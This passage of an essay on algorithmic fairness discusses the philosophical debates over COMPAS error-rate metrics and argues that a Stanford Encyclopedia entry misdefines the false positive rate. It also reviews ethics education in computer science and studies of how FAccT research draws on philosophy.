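The false positive rate is 64 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B, but every figure is equal among the matched people. If past arrests are a fair basis for prediction, these equal figures show that the tool treats similar people similarly. If A has more arrests because police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily, matching people by arrests hides what A's members are complaining about. The encyclopedia reports a deeper objection from Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who think that such differences are part of what it is to belong to a race or sex in an unequal society. On their view,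 an auditor can't vary only race and hold everything else constant.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) also offers a mathematical way to reduce the conflict. It introduces Spanning, a weaker relative of calibration that a tool can satisfy together with equalized odds outside trivial cases. This gives designers another option, but someone still has to argue that the weaker condition is all that fairness requires.

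### Where agreement has formed

Philosophers agree more about the limits of fairness metrics than about which one to use. Hu describes their findings as broadly negative, in that few metrics might be necessary for fairness and none is sufficient. Hedden reports that statistical parity is widely rejected. Hedden, Hellman, and Babic and Johnson King all allow that unequal errors can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves.

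If these results are right, ProPublica could not use a gap in false positive rates alone to prove that COMPAS was biased, and Northpointe could not use predictive parity to prove that it was fair.

Philosophers have not agreed on whether fairness requires calibration. Hedden thinks it may, while Eva and Lippert-Rasmussen deny that it does. They also disagree about whether unequal errors are ever unfair in themselves. Grant thinks they can be, and Lazar and Stone object to avoidable gaps that leave disadvantaged groups with worse predictions. The question underlying both disputes is whether one can judge whether a predictor is fair without knowing the history of the groups.

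Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. As Hu points out, Eva writes about fairness to groups, Hedden about fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, and Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, about non-discrimination. Eva's tool could be fair to old drivers as a group but unfair to one old driver with good credit, so Eva and Hedden need not contradict each other.

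Even agreement on a metric might not settle what a court should do. In *Fairness*, Vredenburgh (2022) finds calibration a compelling measure of fairness but argues that fairness has no value where background institutions are unjust, so other demands of justice should come first. Someone who accepts this could agree that COMPAS was fair and still want judges to stop using it.

### An error in the encyclopedia

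Computer scientists have misread Rawls, but philosophers also make mistakes about metrics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness, listed in *New in this Archive* on 30 July 2025, still misdefined the false positive rate in June 2026. It divided the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait by "the total number of people predicted to have the trait", which gives the false discovery rate. The correct divisor is the number of people who lack the trait.

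The difference is large for the risk tool that assesses groups A and B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (wrong flags divided by all non-reoffenders) | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags divided by all flags) | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 |

On the entry's definition, the tool treats the groups equally. The false discovery rate is one minus the share of flags that are correct, so requiring it to be equal across groups is the same as requiring predictive parity. The definition therefore replaces ProPublica's metric with Northpointe's, which removes the disagreement over COMPAS.

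It also makes the entry contradict itself. The entry correctly reports the impossibility theorem for predictive parity and equalized odds. But under the entry's definition of the false positive rate and the usual definition of the false negative rate, the tool in the example satisfies both metrics, because it also misses the same share of reoffenders in each group.

This looks like a slip rather than a misunderstanding. Elsewhere, the entry correctly describes ProPublica's complaint as concerning people who did not reoffend. Hellman, who wrote the entry, had also used the right denominator in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. There she imagined a medical test for two groups, Greens and Blues, and counted how many of the 34 healthy Greens and 62 healthy Blues got a correct result. Hedden defines the rate correctly too, so the arguments about coins and error ratios don't depend on the mistake.

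Still, newcomers are likely to start with an encyclopedia, and one who relied on this definition could not understand what ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about. A computer scientist would probably have noticed the problem at once. *Parity Measures*, a set of online course notes, sorts metrics by whether their denominators group people by actual condition or by prediction. The encyclopedia could correct its entry by replacing "predicted to have the trait" with "who lack the trait".

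## What practitioners owe, and how collaboration has gone

Philosophers and computer scientists can catch each other's mistakes, such as when a philosopher gets a denominator wrong or a computer scientist credits Rawls with a view he rejected. What the two fields owe each other beyond getting the facts right is less clear. Critics have asked researchers in fair machine learning to describe accurately the views of the philosophers they cite, to state the moral assumption behind a metric, to know the standing objections to it, and to let argument change what they build. These demands rest on different reasons, and a researcher could accept one and refuse the others.

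### Why each debt might bind

The obligation to cite accurately is the easiest to defend, because it follows from the ordinary rules of scholarship. Many computer scientists have not read *A Theory of Justice*, so they rely on papers that summarise it, and a mistake in one paper can pass into the next. The obligation is small, though, because researchers can meet it by citing nobody, and can correct a misreading of Rawls by removing the reference to him.

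Defendants, legislators and others outside the field can't dispute the moral assumption behind a metric unless someone tells them about it. Arif Khan and colleagues add that practitioners also need to know the assumption, so that they can choose between two metrics and understand why someone with different moral beliefs rejects the one they chose.

This obligation is strongest for anyone who recommends a metric. A consultant who tells a court to equalize false positive rates is asking it to accept other errors, and owes the people who will suffer them a reason, whereas Chouldechova needed no theory of justice to prove her theorem. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) also don't demand a theory of justice in every paper, but warn that if a paper leaves the meaning of "justice" unstated, some conception will fill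 the gap by default.

Developers have reason to know the objections to a fairness metric, just as engineers have reason to know how earlier bridges failed. Parfit stated the levelling-down objection in 1995, so a developer whose software levels down can't claim that nobody foresaw the problem. But philosophers have objected to every well-known metric, and few developers have time to read all the objections. It would be more realistic to expect the people who write widely used fairness software to know them. They could include the main objections to each metric in the documentation for the function that enforces it.

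The most demanding request is that practitioners let philosophical argument change the design, or even lead them to abandon it. Otherwise a team can cite Rawls correctly, state its assumptions, list the objections and still release exactly the tool it had planned. But an individual engineer often can't stop such a release, and people can't owe what they can't do. The larger obligation falls on whoever decides to sell or buy the tool. The engineer may owe only a clear report of the problem to someone who can act on it.

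### What philosophers owe in return

Philosophers who join the debate need to get the statistics right, because an error like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can turn one side's metric into the other's. They may also owe people principles they can use to make decisions. In *Translation Tutorial*, the outline of a conference session, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) blame the gap between theories and code partly on a lack of guidance in political philosophy itself. They say researchers have applied its doctrines in areas where it offers little or no guidance.

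The complaint is unfair to Rawls, who wrote about constitutions and did not claim to offer a metric for bail decisions. It has more force against philosophers who write about risk scores. If they tell a court that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, the court will want to know what to look at instead. Hellman's advice to check the data for inaccuracy and past injustice is one answer, but a proof that no metric is sufficient doesn't tell the court what to check.

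It also matters whose problems philosophers think about. In *On the inequity of ethics*, Winnie Ma, who taught philosophy in London before leaving for law school, notes that white people received 84 per cent of American philosophy doctorates in 2018. Ma argues that ethicists from comfortable backgrounds may be insensitive to the concerns of people with less money. The paper calls for more accessible philosophical training, and also asks how far competent moral reflection requires it. Defendants may be able to explain how a week in jail would harm them, so a philosopher who advises courts on error rates has good reason to ask them.

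### Michelson's two steps

Michelson gives researchers a specific procedure that begins with choosing a domain, meaning an area of social life such as bail or healthcare rather than a type of algorithm. Software that predicts reoffending and software that predicts patients' needs can fail in the same technical way, because the recorded outcome (an arrest or a medical bill) is a less accurate measure for one race than for another. But one metric may not suit both, because the injustice in court concerns equal treatment before the law and the injustice in the hospital concerns access to care.

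Researchers then list several harms that could arise in that domain before picking one and looking for a metric that measures it. The order matters to Michelson because he thinks, as Walzer did, that different principles apply in different areas of life, so it makes little sense to ask which principles are relevant before choosing the area.

Michelson applies the procedure to pricing software. In 2015, American prosecutors brought a case against David Topkins, who had agreed with other sellers of posters on Amazon to use a particular pricing algorithm that kept prices high. This was a crime because the sellers had an agreement; American law allows two neighbouring petrol stations to raise their prices in step without one. The worry is that pricing programs could learn to raise prices in step across a whole market without any agreement, although when Michelson wrote in 2023 the evidence for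 this came entirely from simulations.

For the domain, Michelson chooses online marketplaces such as Amazon's, leaving open whether high-speed financial trading belongs with them. The list of harms is more varied than a comparison between races would suggest:

- All customers may pay more than they would in a competitive market.
- Poorer customers may be unable to afford essential goods.
- Software may charge some customers more than others, along lines that no discrimination law recognises.

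Michelson uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative harms, which one can identify only by comparing people, and noncomparative harms, which require no such comparison. Michelson picks a noncomparative harm, overcharging everyone, and measures it by the average profit gain, which depends only on the firms' profits.

The list is useful because it shows researchers that the chosen metric covers only one of the three harms. Suppose an item costs sellers $10 to supply, and 100 people buy it at that price. If software pushes the price to $15 and 60 people still buy, the sellers gain 60 × $5 = $300, and the metric rises. It does not count the 40 people who now go without, or measure whether the other 60 can spare the money.

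Michelson calls the burden on researchers "fairly minimal". They need no deep knowledge of ethics and can continue their main lines of research much as before. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but researchers only have to state an assumption, and none of the steps prompts them to conclude that no metric would help. Michelson admits that the framework offers no systematic way of finding the harms in a domain. Because it leaves research practice largely unchanged, it may also be open to Fazelpour and Lipton's objection to small-scale ideal theories.

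### Goals before formulas

Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) argue in *The Long Arc of Fairness* that decision-makers should state their goal in ethical terms, with attention to local history, before they look for a formula that expresses it. They should then model how a policy would affect that goal over the years. Philosophers and the people affected can dispute the goal, social scientists can test whether the formula captures it, and data can show whether the policy has the effects its supporters claim.

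Their main example is the quota for women on company boards, which Norway set at 40 per cent in 2006. A 2013 report for the European Commission gave three aims for such measures: improving the disadvantaged group's ability to compete, limiting the damage that unequal family duties do to women's careers, and achieving balanced representation. Balanced representation looks like statistical parity, and a company could achieve it at once by changing its board members.

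Suppose, though, that women make up 20 per cent of the candidates whom companies consider qualified. A 40 per cent quota can hold their share of seats at 40 per cent while the law lasts, but if nothing else changes, the share will drift back towards 20 per cent once the law ends. Schwöbel and Remmers conclude that a quota which has to run forever has not produced equality, and that a better goal would be to improve women's ability to compete. That might mean changing what companies count as a qualification instead of changing the women. They also consider evidence that quotas can change the pool of candidates by supplying role models, in which case a temporary quota could also serve the revised goal.

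In this example, a question about a formula led to a revised moral aim, so each kind of reasoning corrected the other. But the example concerns board appointments, which people make without software, so it illustrates a method without showing that a developer has used it.

Neither proposal deals much with who has the authority to set the goal. Himmelreich takes up this problem in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), which is mainly about self-driving cars. Writers on the ethics of these cars tend to rely on moral theories or on social science. Himmelreich thinks neither is enough on its own, because people have to decide together how the cars should behave. Political philosophy adds concerns about pluralism, people's agency and legitimate authority.

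A manufacturer deciding how fast its cars may pass a school could get a speed from a moral theory or an average opinion from a survey. But a parent and a delivery driver who disagree about the speed will also want to know whether the manufacturer had any right to decide, and whether a passenger can override its decision. The same questions apply to risk scores, because a court's choice of metric binds defendants who reject it. An engineer can't make a company's authority legitimate by reading about legitimacy, so Himmelreich's argument implies more duties for legislators and regulators than for the people who write the code.

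### Teaching philosophy to computer scientists

Arif Khan and colleagues ran a session called "Fairness and Friends" at FAccT, the field's main conference, in 2021. The presenters were an artist who works on responsible data science, a former philosophy professor and a computer scientist, and they illustrated the ideas with comics. They scheduled 25 of the 90 minutes for versions of equality of opportunity and the objections to them, 15 for fairness metrics and 20 for systems that are fair but unjust. This was enough time to introduce the objections but hardly enough to teach participants how to answer them.

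Harvard has tried a more sustained approach. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, founded its Embedded EthiCS programme in 2017, according to The Harvard Crimson. The programme pairs philosophy graduate students with computer science teachers, and together they find a moral question that arises from the course material, according to the Harvard Gazette. In one module, students in a computer security course discussed whether a company may hack a hacker to recover stolen data (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Most courses include only one such class per semester.

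The programme's pilot evaluation, in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), used short surveys after each class. In every course, more than 80 per cent of students agreed that the session was interesting, and in all but two courses more than 80 per cent wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. These are good results for a new programme, but they measure students' interest, not whether they became better at choosing a fairness metric.

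*Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, a University of Toronto study, compared students who had an ethics module with students who did not. Somerset's notes on the study give the average scores for interest in ethics and confidence in dealing with it.

| | 217 students with a module | 624 students without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 28.14 | 27.87 |
| After | 32.39 | 28.21 |

The groups started almost level and finished about four points, or 0.6 standard deviations, apart. Further modules may add less. A later study, described in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, found that "more is not necessarily better" and that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, reports that scores fell between semesters but recovered after another module.

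All these figures are based on students' self-reports. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* points out that it is difficult to evaluate whether students will apply what they learn about ethics. Their employers may also give them little chance to do so. Moore (2020), in *Towards a more representative politics in the ethics of computer science*, proposes moving away from strict ethics curricula and including examples of political action, such as work with legislators and direct action, because engineers can do more than make engineering decisions. This proposal addresses the hardest of the four obligations, since an engineer who spots a moral problem but has no influence over the product may need colleagues or a legislator to get it changed.

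### How the fields use each other

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified all 224 papers that the FAccT conference published from 2018 to 2021. It counted 69 per cent as about fairness, and most of these examined differences in outcomes between groups. It labelled 61.3 per cent of all papers as science and engineering and 11.3 per cent, about 25 papers, as philosophy. These labels don't measure collaboration, because a philosopher can write a paper alone, and a technical paper can make good use of a philosophical argument without being labelled philosophy.

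Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, but only 60 replied. They rated the conference well for exposing members to other disciplines (an average of 3.95), but were less positive about how the mix of disciplines had affected peer review (3.11). One complained of a "lack of integration" with philosophers. Another said that people read a handful of papers from outside their area and "then think they can produce new scholarship on that basis". Respondents gave philosophy, history and culture comparatively low ratings for merit and impact, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be because philosophers have better places to publish. Because so few people replied, the answers are better evidence of what some members complain about than of how common the complaints are.

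Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* that more philosophy would not necessarily help, because the main Western traditions in ethics look for universal principles and so draw attention away from the people whom software harms. To see how common such abstraction was, they read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at FAccT and AIES, another AI ethics conference. Two people independently assessed 91 per cent of the papers and agreed closely.

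Birhane and colleagues classed 52 per cent of the papers as concrete, meaning they dealt with actual applications or particular groups of people. Forty per cent of the papers did not mention any effect of algorithms on people, though that share fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021. Many papers tested a method on ProPublica's COMPAS data without discussing how police and courts had produced the data, or whether a better risk score would leave black communities worse off.

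That criticism of the COMPAS papers is convincing, but the number of abstract papers is a poor guide to quality. The classification treats thought experiments as a mark of abstraction, so it would count Hedden's coin example and Parfit's example of blinding the sighted as abstract. Yet the objection that Parfit's example illustrates helped expose a fault in real fairness software. Birhane and colleagues accept that abstraction has its uses and that it is not always clear what counts as abstract.

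More recently, *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences and found largely different definitions of fairness. All 45 reviews defined it as the absence of discrimination in a system's results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system, but 23 of the 25 human-sciences papers described it as shaped by history and power. Seven of the 25 argued that people should refuse to build some technologies, such as surveillance systems, because nothing can make them fair. Only one software engineering review proposed educating developers or users, compared with seven human-sciences papers.

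The choice of samples explains part of this contrast. The search terms for the human sciences included sociology, law, economics and many other fields, but not philosophy. The selection criteria also favoured papers on the social effects of algorithms and critiques of engineers' methods. Only three of the 25 papers treated fairness as a principle to work out by moral reasoning, but that count is weak evidence of how philosophers see fairness.

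Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka sort Western ideas of justice into six conceptions (capitalist, socialist, utilitarian, communitarian, fundamental rights and social justice) and ask of each what people are owed, on what basis, and who should receive it. They then imagine how a designer who held each conception would have approached COMPAS. A utilitarian would weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release, and so would want a prediction of reoffending. A socialist would ask what the defendant and any dependent children need. A believer in fundamental rights might build no risk score at all, because defendants cannot contest a calculation about their future the way they can contest an accusation about their past.

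This is more informative than another comparison of error rates, because ProPublica and Northpointe both discussed the score without asking whether courts should detain people based on predictions. But the map simplifies the theories it draws on. It takes fundamental rights from Rawls, then groups them with conceptions that distribute by achievement, treating being human as the achievement. Rawls rejected distribution by desert and would probably have found this grouping odd. A designer who used the map would still need to read Rawls before citing him.

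### Authority without change

None of these studies shows that collaboration between philosophers and computer scientists has changed a system in use. Laufer and colleagues asked members for their views rather than trying to trace deployments, and members generally thought the field had had less practical impact than one might expect. Companies also seldom publish their reasons for redesigning or dropping a product, so an outsider could easily miss a success.

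The philosophical argument about levelling down comes closest to changing practice, because developers can now use the OxonFair toolkit to enforce minimum rates instead of strict parity. The toolkit's availability is not yet evidence that a hospital or a bank treats anyone differently.

Some critics suspect that citing philosophers mainly makes a product look respectable. One of Laufer and colleagues' respondents warned that companies can adopt parts of the field's work in ways that barely help the people affected, or even harm them by lending the systems "a false sense of legitimacy". Ma describes the wider practice of "ethics-washing", in which a company makes a show of concern but does little, and adds that appearing ethical may cost less than being ethical. Critics also complain that technology companies give too few resources to their ethics teams, which Ma notes are often the last hired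 and the first fired.

Theories of justice are easy to use this way because they are prestigious and flexible. Researchers have drawn at least six metrics from Rawls's second principle, so a vendor could choose the metric that suits its product and then look for a passage to support it. A judge who reads that a tool follows the difference principle cannot easily tell whether the principle influenced the tool's design or appears only in its marketing.

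A company's citation of philosophy can also be used against it. If a vendor claims to put the worst off first, a defendant's lawyer can ask who the worst off are, how the vendor measured their welfare, and which more profitable design it rejected for their sake. A vendor that can't answer the last question probably added the philosophy after designing the product. But the lawyer can find this out only if a court or regulator makes the vendor answer. Ma left academic philosophy partly to affect law and policy more directly, and reports from law school that the legal profession may have even greater problems of inequity and privilege.
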